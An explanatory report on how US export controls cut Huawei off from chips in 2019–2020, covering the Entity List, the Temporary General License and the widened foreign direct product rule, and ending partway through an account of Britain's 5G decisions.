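# The Entity List and the Foreign Direct Product Rule against Huawei, 2019–2020

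## Huawei, 5G and the reach of US export law

Between May 2019 and August 2020, the United States used its export law to cut off Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment and phones, first from American technology and then from chips that foreign factories made with that technology. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may receive items under US export jurisdiction only with a licence. In 2020 it widened the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) against Huawei. The rule extends US export jurisdiction to some goods made abroad with American technology.

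In the same years, several US allies decided to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. Their reasons are disputed. One view is that the loss of chips made Huawei an unreliable supplier, another that alliance ties and American diplomacy swayed the allies, and a third that domestic politics drove the decisions. The dispute matters beyond 5G because the United States has since used the same legal method to restrict China's access to chips for artificial intelligence, beginning in October 2022 (Voetelink 2023, *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*).

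### Huawei in early 2019

Ren Zhengfei, a former member of the Chinese army's engineer corps, founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987. The company began by importing telephone switches. In the early 1990s it started developing its own products, which it sold first to rural communities in China. By the end of that decade it had large contracts with the army and with cities such as Beijing. *Huawei and U.S. Law* (Mulligan and Linebaugh, 2021), a report for the US Congress, says Huawei had since become the world's largest manufacturer of telecommunications equipment. How much it owed to state support is contested. US officials pointed to tens of billions of dollars in subsidised finance, while Huawei called the sums comparatively small.

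Huawei also made phones, and in the first quarter of 2019 only Samsung shipped more smartphones. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the processors for Huawei's better phones and many of the chips in its network equipment, but owned no factory to make them.

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network consists of the antennas and base stations across the country that exchange radio signals with phones. The core is a much smaller set of central systems that verify subscribers' identities, track where their phones are, and route calls and data. The access network accounts for most of the equipment and spending. A spy would learn more from the core, because everyone's traffic and records pass through it, while a single base station handles only its own neighbourhood. But a supplier able to switch off thousands of base stations at once could still bring down a country's network.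 A government could therefore decide that it was enough to keep a distrusted supplier out of the core, or that letting it supply base stations was still too risky.

US officials wanted allies to exclude Huawei from both parts. They argued, mainly from Chinese law and politics, that Huawei could not refuse if the Chinese government told it to hand over data or build in a "backdoor", a hidden means of access. In 2010 a group of senators had raised another danger, that someone might disrupt or misroute American communications through Chinese equipment. Huawei denied building backdoors for the Chinese government. Mulligan and Linebaugh report that outside analysts had reached no uniform conclusion about the security of its products, and do not offer their own. Excluding Huawei was also expensive for many operators, because the first 5G networks ran on top of existing 4G ones. An operator that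 had bought its 4G base stations from Huawei often had to replace those too if it wanted another supplier for 5G.

American suspicion of Huawei long predated 5G. In 2007 Huawei and the investment firm Bain Capital tried to buy into 3Com, a US company that supplied cybersecurity systems to the American military. Bain dropped the deal when the committee that reviews foreign investment prepared to recommend blocking it. In 2010 Sprint excluded Huawei from a multi-billion-dollar network contract at the urging of officials and members of Congress. The next year Huawei published an open letter inviting a formal investigation to clear its name. The House intelligence committee investigated, and in 2012 it advised the country to view the expansion of Chinese telecoms companies in the US market "with suspicion". Congress then passed successive laws that increasingly restricted what federal agencies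 could buy. The defence act for 2019 barred agencies even from contracting with companies that used Huawei equipment as a substantial part of their own systems.

These measures limited Huawei's sales in the United States but not what it could buy. Limits on buying could do much more harm, as ZTE, China's second-largest equipment maker, found in 2018. US export restrictions cut it off from American semiconductors, and it reportedly had to suspend operations for a time. Huawei was less exposed to such a cutoff because it could design many of its own chips and have them made in Taiwan.

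### How an advanced chip is made

HiSilicon's engineers start by describing in code what a chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then does work that nobody can do by hand: it converts that description into logic gates, arranges billions of transistors on the chip, routes the wiring between them, and checks that signals will arrive on time and that the factory can manufacture the design. Three suppliers dominated the EDA market in 2019: Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that the German group Siemens had bought in 2017.

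The finished design is a file of geometric patterns. HiSilicon sent its most advanced designs to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC made the Kirin 980, a phone processor HiSilicon announced in 2018, using its 7-nanometre process, then the most advanced in commercial use.

The foundry transfers the patterns to a set of masks, which work like stencils, and builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine light through a mask to print the pattern, and etch away what the pattern does not protect. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or measure the result and look for defects. The cycle repeats for weeks before the disc is ready for cutting, packaging and testing.

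No one country supplies all these machines. The most advanced printing equipment comes from ASML in the Netherlands, and Japanese firms are strong in several steps. But three Californian companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, were so well established in deposition, etching and inspection that no foundry ran an advanced line without American equipment. A chip could therefore be designed in Shenzhen, made in Taiwan and soldered into a base station in China, contain no American parts, and still depend on American software for its design and American machines for its manufacture. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020), by the law firm Akin Gump, quotes Keith Krach, then an under secretary at the US State Department, making this point about Huawei's own semiconductors in May 2020.

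That dependence gave the United States a possible way to restrict Huawei's supply of chips. Whether it had the legal authority to do so depended on the scope of the export regulations.

### What makes an item subject to the EAR

In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the German engineering company Bosch would pay a $36 million penalty (BIS, 2026). Over four years from September 2020, Bosch had shipped about $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates. The goods were foreign-produced and shipped from outside the United States.

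BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. A sale needs a licence from BIS only if it meets two conditions. First, the item must be "subject to the EAR", meaning within US export jurisdiction. If it is not, the regulations require no licence, whoever the buyer is. Second, the regulations must require a licence for that particular item, destination and recipient.

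BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item a code and a reason for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. Most simple consumer goods are not on it and can usually be exported without a licence. The Entity List restricts exports by recipient, so a sale to a listed company may need a licence even if anyone else in the same country could buy the same goods without one. BIS may also review these applications more strictly. It normally judges applications to ship national-security items to ordinary Chinese companies on their merits, including whether the use is civilian. For most parties on the Entity List, it applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve.

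Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods in transit. Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* (2022) describes three ways an item outside the country can also be subject to the EAR.

The simplest basis for US export jurisdiction over an item is US origin. A processor made in Arizona remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) after a distributor in Singapore buys it. To send it on to China, the distributor needs whatever licence the American maker would have needed.

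Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item becomes subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. The share is usually 25 per cent, but it is 10 per cent for items going to embargoed countries or countries the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. For a few very sensitive components, any amount is enough.

Suppose a Japanese company makes a radio module and sells it to Huawei in China for $100. If the module contains $20 of controlled US parts, the US share is 20 per cent, which is below the threshold. The module is therefore not subject to the EAR on this ground, and the company needs no US licence even though Huawei is on the Entity List. If the module contains $30 of controlled US parts, the share is 30 per cent and the whole module is subject to the EAR. The sale to Huawei then needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse.

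Only "controlled" US parts count, meaning those that would themselves need a licence to go to the destination country. Suppose $60 of the module's value is American but $40 of that is ordinary components that anyone may ship to China. The countable share is still 20 per cent, and the module stays outside the reach of US export law. Akin Gump mentions press reports that the Commerce Department considered a tougher version for Huawei in 2020, with a threshold of 10 per cent and uncontrolled content included, which would have caught all three modules.

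Even the stricter version would not have covered a HiSilicon chip made by TSMC. The design software and etching machine used to produce the chip are not part of it, so its US content is about 0%. The FDPR, the last of the three routes to US jurisdiction, is the only one based on how an item was made instead of what it contains.

### The FDPR before 2020

Writers on the FDPR usually date it to 1959, but the evidence is thinner than the repetition suggests. An Akin Gump client note dates the rule's creation to May 1959 and its recent form to April 1996. Voetelink takes the 1959 date from that note, and *Out of Control* (Teter 2026), a law journal comment, takes it from an article by WireScreen, a commercial data company. The note carries some weight because its lead author, Kevin Wolf, used to run export administration at the Commerce Department and signed a revision of the rule in 2010. The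 1959 date is probably right, but only the 1996 date has official support. BIS records that in 1996 it added the two parts of the EAR that held the rule.

*Foreign Direct Products of U.S. Technology* (2010), a revision published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, shows how narrow the older rule was. The rule covered a foreign-made item outside the United States only if the item met all three of its tests.

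- **Technology.** The item had to be the "direct product" of US technology or software sensitive enough that a foreign recipient had to promise in writing not to pass it, or certain things made with it, to countries of concern.
- **Product.** The item itself had to be under national security controls.
- **Destination.** The item had to be on its way to a country of national security concern, a group that included China, or to one of five states that the United States classed as supporters of terrorism: Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

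"Direct product" means the immediate result of using the technology. If a foreign engineer uses American know-how to develop a separate foreign process, and a factory then uses that process to make a chip, the chip is arguably too far removed to count. An item could also meet the technology test in a second way, which became important later. According to BIS's *Reexports and Offshore Transactions*, it qualified if it came from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that was itself the direct product of sensitive US technology. Versions of the rule had used the phrase "major component" since 1964, but companies had to work out for themselves which machines counted until 2022, when BIS defined the phrase for all versions as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

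The 2010 text covers items under national security controls, which are largely dual-use goods, so Teter's description of the early rule as aimed at military products is slightly inaccurate. BIS added separate versions for military items and satellites only in 2013 and 2014. But Teter's larger point, that the three tests together kept the rule narrow and uncontroversial, fits the text well.

Lawyers disagree about how far a state may take this kind of jurisdiction. Voetelink calls the link between the United States and such goods about the thinnest imaginable, yet argues that international law can in principle allow it, because a state may act beyond its borders to protect its vital security. Voetelink also argues that the US government should justify its decisions better. Teter accepts the security reasoning when the product is dangerous or when the listed buyers are few and plainly threatening,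 but objects to the form the rule took from 2020, which can cover an old laptop or a games console if the buyer is listed. They disagree mainly about whether the customer alone can pose a security threat when the goods are harmless.

Before 2020 the rule did not depend on who the customer was, which is why Huawei's ordinary chips escaped it. A chip that failed any one of the rule's tests was beyond US jurisdiction. For example, a phone processor that TSMC made for HiSilicon in 2019 passed the destination test because it was going to China, but it failed the product test because phone processors are mass-market civilian parts and were not normally under national security controls. Such a chip would often have failed the technology test as well, because the United States controls much of the American software and know-how behind everyday chips only for anti-terrorism reasons, and technology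 in those categories did not count under the old rule.

Adding Huawei to the Entity List could not change that result, because the list restricts only items already subject to the EAR. American companies needed licences to supply Huawei from May 2019, but TSMC could keep making HiSilicon's processors with American machines without applying to BIS for a licence. Krach called this a loophole. It followed from the rule as written, because the product test had kept ordinary civilian goods out of the FDPR for decades.

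## How the 2019 and 2020 rules worked

### The listing of May 2019

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, along with 68 of its affiliates in 26 countries and territories. Thirty-five of the affiliates were in mainland China, and three of those were HiSilicon companies, which design Huawei's chips. If BIS had not listed them, a supplier could have refused Huawei and kept selling to HiSilicon.

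A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so any one of those departments could keep Huawei on the list once it was there.

The legal test is low. According to BIS's Federal Register notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company has acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. For Huawei, the committee cited a 13-count indictment in a federal court in New York. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had caused goods, technology and banking services to go from the United States to Iran without the Treasury licence that sanctions law requires, and had conspired to obstruct the Treasury office that enforces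 the sanctions.

In the 2019 notice, BIS accused Huawei of violating sanctions but did not mention 5G or espionage. Those concerns may still have played a part, since BIS offered the indictment only as an illustration. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes punishment over Iran as the original stated purpose and Huawei's 5G business as the initial focus of the national security concern.

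BIS listed the affiliates because it expected Huawei to buy through them otherwise, and it made no separate accusation against each one. For all 69 companies, it required a licence for every item subject to the EAR, applied a presumption of denial, and withdrew the licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled goods without applying. *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions, Aims to Close Loopholes*, a note from the law firm Wiley, points out that the licence requirement covered off-the-shelf electronic components, commercial software and the most basic technology. Goods already on their way to a port on 16 May could complete the journey.

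Three months later, again fearing evasion, BIS listed 46 more affiliates in 23 countries, bringing the total to 115. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names Huawei's companies in Australia, France, India, Italy and Sweden, its main British company, and two more HiSilicon companies.

These restrictions limited what Huawei could receive but did not restrict its sales. In August 2019 BIS confirmed that the listing created no licence requirement for imports into the United States, even from Huawei. The listing also did not cover services, unless they involved supplying Huawei with goods, software or technology subject to the EAR. It therefore did not prohibit a British or German operator from buying Huawei's base stations, though the restrictions could affect Huawei's ability to keep making and supporting them.

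### The Temporary General License

An immediate, complete cutoff would have hurt Huawei's customers as well as Huawei. Phone companies, some of them American, needed software fixes for networks already in service. On 20 May 2019, four days after the listing, BIS issued a 90-day Temporary General License.

BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed four kinds of dealings with Huawei. Suppliers could maintain networks already running under contracts dated 16 May or earlier, and could support Huawei phone models on sale by that date. Researchers could tell Huawei about security flaws in its products, and engineers could work with Huawei in international 5G standards bodies.

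For these purposes the licence restored the rules that had applied before the listing. A spare part still needed a licence if it had needed one for China in April 2019, but otherwise it did not. The exporter had to write and keep a statement explaining how each shipment qualified. None of the four permissions covered chips for new phones or new networks, so the licence was not how Huawei stayed in production.

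BIS extended the licence in August 2019 but tightened its terms. It excluded general-purpose computers and chipmaking equipment from the support that suppliers could give to existing networks. It allowed software updates that fixed bugs or closed security holes, but not ones that added functions. It also shifted responsibility for signing the statement to the Huawei company receiving the goods, which had to promise to show its records to US officials on request. But the revised licence widened support for "handsets" to include tablets, smart watches and home internet equipment.

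The August revision also dropped the permission for standards work. BIS said that existing rules were enough, because technology anyone may freely obtain is not subject to the EAR. Companies objected that they needed to take part in writing international standards. In June 2020 BIS partly gave way and let them release low-sensitivity technology in standards bodies where Huawei was a member.

By then BIS was deciding whether to keep the licence. It had asked for comments in March 2020 and received 25. The 13 from companies and trade associations all supported the licence, and the 12 from individuals, some of them anonymous, were highly critical of Huawei, the licence or the Commerce Department. Some companies told BIS that as many as a quarter of rural American carriers ran Huawei equipment, and that replacing it would take time and money. In May 2020 BIS extended the licence to 13 August.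 *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule*, a legal commentary JD Supra published that month, noted official hints that this extension might be the last.

### How Huawei kept its chips

Huawei kept obtaining advanced chips for a year after the listing, some of them from American companies. CSIS names Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx among the firms that continued to sell to it directly. They could do so because many of their chips were made outside the United States. Under the EAR, a chip made in Taiwan is a foreign-made item even if it carries an American company's name, so the de minimis rule applies. The controlled American parts in such a chip usually made up far less than 25 per cent of its value, so the seller needed no licence.

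Foreign companies had even less reason to stop selling to Huawei. Bown's *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020) attributes the failure of the first controls to Huawei's purchases of chips from Taiwan and South Korea. These sales were also lawful, because neither the de minimis rule nor the older FDPR covered the chips.

Huawei also replaced American chips with HiSilicon designs made by foreign foundries. People in the industry told CSIS that this substitution cost US companies more revenue than the ban itself did. The sources are anonymous and come from an industry that disliked the controls, so their comparison deserves some caution. But the Commerce Department described the same substitution when it changed the rules in May 2020.

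The listing restricted HiSilicon's access to new copies of design software and to updates. Those from American suppliers were subject to the EAR, so on the wording of the 2019 notice they needed a licence from 16 May 2019. CSIS dates the ban on renewals and updates to 2020, which looks a year late. HiSilicon's existing copies still worked, and nothing in the 2019 rules made a chip design subject to the EAR merely because an engineer in Shenzhen had drawn it with American software.

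Finally, while the purchases were still legal, Huawei stockpiled far more critical chips than it immediately needed, and no later rule required it to give them back.

Officials treated much of this as misconduct. In *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the U.S. Department of Commerce press release announcing the May 2020 rule change, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross accused Huawei of undermining the restrictions "through an indigenization effort", meaning its switch to its own chips. He added that a responsible company does not behave this way. Yet the 2019 rules had allowed the switch, and Ross conceded this in the same statement when he said the department had to amend them.

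### Footnote 1: May 2020

The amendment took effect on 15 May 2020, a year after the listing. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which is binding immediately while the agency collects comments. The Federal Register published it four days later (*Export Administration Regulations*, 2020).

BIS kept the existing FDPR and added a second version that applied only to named companies. It wrote the new test into footnote 1 of the Entity List and attached the footnote to the entries for Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that BIS could add more names to the footnote whenever it chose.

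Footnote 1 dropped the older FDPR's product test, so an ordinary phone processor could now qualify. It replaced the test of destination country with a test of whether the item was going to Huawei. It also greatly relaxed the technology test. BIS listed 16 codes from the Commerce Control List, covering software and technology for electronics, computers and telecommunications. Eight of them, ending in 991 to 994, cover less sensitive, everyday material that the older rule had left out.

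Footnote 1 then set out two ways in which a foreign-made item could become subject to the EAR.

- **Paragraph (a): Huawei's own work.** Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced or developed the item, and the item was the direct product of software or technology that was subject to the EAR and fell under one of the 16 codes.
- **Paragraph (b): factory output.** The item came from a plant outside the United States, the plant or a "major component" of it was the direct product of American software or technology under those codes, and the item was also the direct product of software or technology that Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced or developed.

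BIS's example for paragraph (a) is a circuit design. When HiSilicon's engineers laid out a processor with American EDA software, the resulting design file was a foreign-made item that paragraph (a) made subject to the EAR. The same applied if they used foreign software that was itself subject to the EAR, for example because it contained enough controlled American code.

Huawei already had its own designs, but it also needed the chips, which fell under paragraph (b). When TSMC makes a processor that HiSilicon designed, both of the paragraph's conditions are met. TSMC's production line includes etching machines built with American technology, each of which is a major component of the plant, and HiSilicon's design is technology that a listed company developed. The finished processor is therefore subject to the EAR, and TSMC needs a licence to send it to Huawei.

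Huawei could not avoid the rule by changing its design software. BIS stated that paragraph (b) applied to a chip made to a Huawei design "whether or not such design is subject to the EAR", so a processor that HiSilicon designed entirely with Chinese software would still have needed a licence if the foundry used American machines.

Buying machines built outside the United States did not help a foundry much either. American equipment companies build some of their tools in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and the footnote covered machines derived from American technology wherever they were built. A machine counted as a major component if it was "essential" to production. When a company later asked what that meant, BIS answered that equipment under the specified codes counted if it was used in any stage of production, from engineering and assembly to inspection and quality assurance. On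 that reading, one inspection machine derived from American technology could bring a whole line's output within the rule.

### No minimum share

Neither paragraph set a minimum American share like the threshold in the de minimis rule. A chip with no American content was subject to the EAR if Huawei had designed it and it was made using a machine derived from American technology. To keep such a chip outside the EAR, a foundry would have had to remove all its American tools, not just buy fewer.

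One company complained about this in its comments to BIS, arguing that several firms usually develop a chip jointly and that elsewhere in the EAR the agency disregards American inputs below a set level. An industry association asked BIS to exempt old technology, such as radio and signal-conversion chips made on processes of 28 nanometres and larger, which it called much less critical for security. BIS refused, replying that the government had considered a technical cut-off before the May rule and had decided instead to review every transaction, as it did for American goods going to listed companies.

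The refusal matters for judging how precise the rule was. The May 2020 press release described the change as narrow and strategic. It was narrow in the number of companies it applied to, but it covered almost anything electronic. BIS explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of official questions and answers, that "plant" is not limited to chip foundries and packaging factories, and that the rule reaches any item made with the specified equipment.

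### What a supplier had to know

A foreign company needed a licence only if it had "knowledge" that the item was destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate. The EAR's definition of knowledge, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, includes awareness of a "high probability" that a fact is true. It also allows officials to infer knowledge from a deliberate refusal to find out, so a foundry could not protect itself by declining to ask where a HiSilicon chip was going.

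This was rarely difficult for a foundry, since HiSilicon was its customer, but it was harder for companies further back in the supply chain. Some told BIS that production lines were long and complex, and asked how they could investigate the "supply chains and design chains" of everyone they dealt with. Under the May rule they had to work out where a chip would end up and whether a Huawei company had developed any of the technology behind it. Many chips combine designs from several firms, and it was unclear how much input from Huawei was enough for the rule to apply.

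### The September cut-off

Advanced chips spend weeks or months in production, and a wafer of HiSilicon processors is useless to any other customer. BIS therefore exempted factory output under paragraph (b) if production had started before 15 May 2020 and the goods left for Huawei by midnight on 14 September. According to the press release, the purpose was to spare foreign foundries immediate economic harm.

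The exemption gave a foundry four months to finish and ship wafers it had already begun. It did not cover wafers that entered production on 16 May or later, so Huawei could not use those months for new orders. BIS was stricter about designs and other items under paragraph (a), exempting only those already at the dock or in transit on 15 May. One company asked BIS to move the September date to 15 November, which it thought more realistic for a production cycle. BIS declined, saying it had consulted many producers beforehand and none of the others had asked for more time.

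### What the May rule left open

In its first form, footnote 1 applied to chips made from Huawei's designs. It did not cover standard chips that another company designed and sold to any customer, even if TSMC made them on the same production line as HiSilicon's. Huawei could therefore still legally buy a competitor's processor after losing its own. CSIS counts these standard chips as one of three sources that remained after May 2020, along with Huawei's stockpile and some less advanced chips for which the United States was still granting licences. Huawei used this gap in the rule to add to its stockpile.

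A less obvious gap in paragraph (a) was that it did not cover a foundry's design rules, which specify how narrow a wire may be or how closely two transistors may sit. A foundry has to supply these rules before anyone can design a chip for it. Even if the foundry produced them with American software, paragraph (a) did not apply, because Huawei had not produced them. BIS later said that listed companies were trying to use such design rules to make Chinese chips that had not been subject to the EAR.

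The gaps follow from how the Commerce Department had described the problem in May, as Huawei's effort to replace American chips with its own. If that had been the whole problem, sales of other companies' chips to Huawei would have been tolerable, or even welcome. One company made this argument in its comments. It suggested that if BIS wanted to stop Huawei designing its own chips for the world's telecoms networks, it should let American firms supply trusted substitutes, and it asked BIS to promise licences. BIS answered that the presumption of denial applied. By August 2020 the aim had become to keep advanced chips from Huawei, whoever designed them.

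### August 2020: chips of anyone's design

The final rule, BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), took effect on 17 August 2020 and removed the Huawei-design condition from both paragraphs of footnote 1. Paragraph (a) then covered any foreign-made item that was the direct product of the specified software or technology, including a foundry's design rules. Paragraph (b) covered any item from a plant with a major component derived from American technology, "no matter from whose design". BIS also stated that the rule covered both finished and unfinished wafers, so a foundry could not avoid it by shipping half-made chips for another factory to complete.

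Without the design condition, the rule had to be tied to Huawei in another way, and BIS broadened that connection too. The May rule had applied to items destined for Huawei, while the August rule applied if the supplier knew that either of two conditions was met.

The rule could require a licence when the seller knew that a foreign-made item would go into a part, component or piece of equipment that Huawei produced, purchased or ordered, or would help to produce or develop one. Suppose a Korean company sells a memory chip to a Malaysian firm that builds circuit boards Huawei has ordered. The Korean company needs a licence if it knows about the order, even though its buyer is Malaysian. Because the rule also covered items used in "production" or "development", foreign-made equipment that the Malaysian firm used to test Huawei's boards could need a licence too, although it would not become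 part of a Huawei product.

The other was that Huawei was a party to the transaction, for example as the purchaser, the end user or a consignee that handled the goods on the way. *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020), a summary by the law firm Orrick, highlights the roles other than end user. If Huawei bought a foreign-made server and had it delivered straight to a customer, the seller needed a licence even though Huawei never handled the server. In a separate rule issued at the same time, BIS extended this test to every company on the Entity List for goods subject to the EAR.

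BIS presented the removal of the design condition partly as a relief for chip suppliers, who no longer had to find out whose engineers had contributed to a design. But they now had to consider what their customers' customers would build and for whom, which can be just as hard to discover.

The Commerce Department again spoke of evasion in its August press release, *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, in which Ross said that Huawei had "worked through third parties" to obtain American technology. Some of this may have been concealment, but openly buying a foreign company's standard chip had been legal until the day of the release.

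BIS also gave a commercial reason in the Federal Register notice, writing that the gap in the May rule had created an "uneven playing field" for companies whose comparable products were subject to the EAR. An American firm that made a chip in the United States could not sell it to Huawei, while a foreign firm could sell a similar one and take the business. According to the press release, Huawei's access to foreign chips made with American technology would now be restricted "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips". Security and fairness to American exporters were both reasons for the change, and neither document shows which mattered more. Bown records that the US chip industry opposed the controls of both 2019 and 2020, despite some sympathy for the concerns behind them.

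Suppliers of standard chips had four weeks to adjust, much less time than HiSilicon's foundries had been given. BIS exempted wafers already in production on 17 August, but kept the foundries' final shipping date of 14 September.

### More affiliates and the end of the temporary licence

The August rule also added 38 affiliates in 21 countries to the Entity List, bringing the number of listed Huawei companies to 153, according to *Commerce Simplifies—But Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei* by the law firm Paul Hastings. Most of the additions were Huawei's cloud computing businesses or its "OpenLabs" in cities such as Paris, Munich and Delhi. BIS also added a British research company with premises in Cambridge and Ipswich. Each of the 38 received the footnote 1 designation, so the rule now covered foreign-made chips for a Huawei data centre in the same way as those for a base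 station.

The Temporary General License had expired four days earlier, and BIS removed it from the regulations. The agency agreed with the companies that the license had helped customers move away from Huawei, but said it had only meant to give them time. BIS kept only one permission, in a new footnote 2, which let people continue to tell Huawei about security flaws in its products if this was part of research needed to keep existing networks reliable.

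Only this small part remained, and the general permissions to maintain existing networks and to support existing phones and home equipment were gone. An American supplier that wanted to send Huawei a replacement part or a software component for a network in Britain now needed a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse. Huawei could still write its own patches and send its own engineers, because the rules restricted what reached Huawei, not what it supplied. But its ability to support its customers would depend increasingly on its stocks and on what it could make without American technology. BIS later explained that the new FDPR did not in itself require a licence to service an item lawfully exported before August 2020, although a replacement part for equipment at a Huawei company might need one on other grounds.

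### Licences for items below 5G

Until August 2020, BIS reviewed every application to supply Huawei under the presumption of denial. The August rule added an exception in a note to footnote 1. If a foreign-made item could support telecoms systems, equipment or devices "at only below the 5G level", such as 4G or 3G, BIS would review the application case by case.

The word "only" limits which items qualify for the milder, case-by-case review. A modem chip that handles 4G and nothing later clearly qualifies, but a power-management chip that fits 4G and 5G phones equally well does not, on a strict reading, because it can support both. Case-by-case review removes the presumption of denial but does not guarantee approval. Officials still weigh the application, with the sophistication of the technology as one factor.

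The note applied to foreign-made items that footnote 1 brought under the EAR, and BIS said that all other applications would face the list's own policy, a presumption of denial. Read literally, this meant that a 4G chip made in Taiwan could get an easier review than a similar chip made in Arizona, even though BIS justified the rule partly as equal treatment for American goods. Officials could still treat the two alike in practice, and BIS wrote that it intended "comparable regulatory treatment".

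The exception shows that by the autumn of 2020 the government was willing to consider letting Huawei keep making older equipment but wanted to keep the company out of 5G. The rule did not commit BIS to approving any particular share of license applications, so how severe the cutoff was below 5G depended on decisions that companies could not predict from the text.

### Two chips compared

Two chips that Huawei might put in a 5G base station illustrate the effect of the four dates. One is a HiSilicon design that TSMC makes. The other is a standard chip that a different foreign company designs and sells to many customers. In this example, both come from production lines with American machines, and neither contains a significant amount of controlled American content or is under national security controls.

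| Date of sale to Huawei | HiSilicon chip made by TSMC | Another foreign company's standard chip |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 May 2019 | Not subject to the EAR. No licence needed. | Not subject to the EAR. No licence needed. |
| From 16 May 2019 | Still not subject to the EAR, so the listing has no effect. No licence needed. | Still not subject to the EAR, so the listing has no effect. No licence needed. |
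| From 15 May 2020 | Subject to the EAR: American machines and a Huawei design. Licence needed, with a presumption of denial. Chips already in production may ship until 14 September. | Not subject to the EAR, because Huawei did not design it. No licence needed. |
| From 17 August 2020 | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial. | Subject to the EAR: American machines, whoever designed it. Licence needed, with a presumption of denial. Chips already in production may ship until 14 September. |

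A chip made in the United States would have needed a licence from the first day of the listing. If the standard chip worked only in 4G equipment, the last cell would read "case-by-case review" instead of "presumption of denial".

Even after August 2020, both chips would have been outside US jurisdiction if the factory had used no American-derived equipment at any stage of production, including testing. Three years later, CSIS wrote that every plant in the world capable of 7-nanometre production still relied on controlled American technology. The rule's effect on Huawei therefore depended on how long that reliance lasted and on whether Chinese and other foreign chipmakers would obey the rule.

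## The case that chip denial decided allied choices

The best evidence that Huawei lost its place in allied 5G networks because it lost access to chips comes from Britain. In January 2020 the British government decided that operators could keep buying Huawei's 5G base stations, within limits. In July it banned new purchases of the company's 5G equipment and told operators to remove what they had already installed. Ministers gave the American chip rule of 15 May as the main reason for the change.

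### January 2020: a cap instead of a ban

By January 2020 American diplomats had been pressing allies for months to exclude Huawei altogether. The British government relied on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, for technical advice. The NCSC (2020) shared much of the American distrust and classed Huawei as a "high risk vendor", partly because Chinese law could compel the company to act against Britain and partly because its engineering was poor. But it advised operators to limit their use of Huawei rather than end it.

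Operators were to keep high-risk vendors out of their network core and away from sites important to national security. In the radio access network, Huawei could supply at most 35 per cent of an operator's 5G base station sites and carry at most 35 per cent of its 5G traffic. The NCSC thought operators above the cap could meet it within three years.

Ciaran Martin, who ran the NCSC until August 2020, explained the reasoning behind the cap to MPs in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). About a dozen companies had supplied radio access equipment a decade earlier, but only Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson remained. Martin thought relying on two suppliers was a weak basis for security, so the NCSC accepted some risk from Huawei to keep a third supplier. He said the cap "probably optimised security on the basis of the available choices".

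The advice allowed an operator to use a high-risk vendor only if the vendor had a risk mitigation strategy that the NCSC had designed and oversaw, a condition that became decisive in July. Huawei was the only vendor with such a strategy. The strategy's main component was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, which tested Huawei products for the British market. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who were British nationals with security clearance. The NCSC directed the work, and Martin chaired the board that oversaw it.

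Every year for five years, Martin assured the government's national security adviser in writing that Britain could manage the risk from Huawei's equipment. But the equipment had faults, and in 2019 the oversight board found "no material progress" on those it had reported the year before. In the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Martin attributed such faults to poor engineering and said they were not direct evidence that the Chinese state had planted backdoors.

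The Entity listing did not disrupt this arrangement. Martin told the sub-committee that the listing triggered an immediate review, but the NCSC found that it did not materially affect Huawei's ability to provide 5G. In a July 2020 summary of its analysis, the NCSC attributed this to the de minimis threshold and to Huawei's stockpiles, which had given the company time to redesign its products. By December 2019 HCSEC had begun to examine the modified products, and the NCSC expected to be able to oversee the changes.

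The government had therefore considered both the American objections and the first round of export restrictions when it chose the cap. Business Cafe's *UK official firm on using Huawei for 5G* quotes Simon McDonald, the head of the Diplomatic Service, telling MPs afterwards that as far as he knew this was "a firm decision". Pressure can build over time, but it had not produced a ban on its own.

### What the May rule changed

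The NCSC began reassessing its advice as soon as the Commerce Department announced the new rule. On 30 June, two weeks before the decision, Martin told the Defence Sub-Committee that the May sanctions were "a different creature" from the listing, because they targeted Huawei's future supply of hardware, especially chips.

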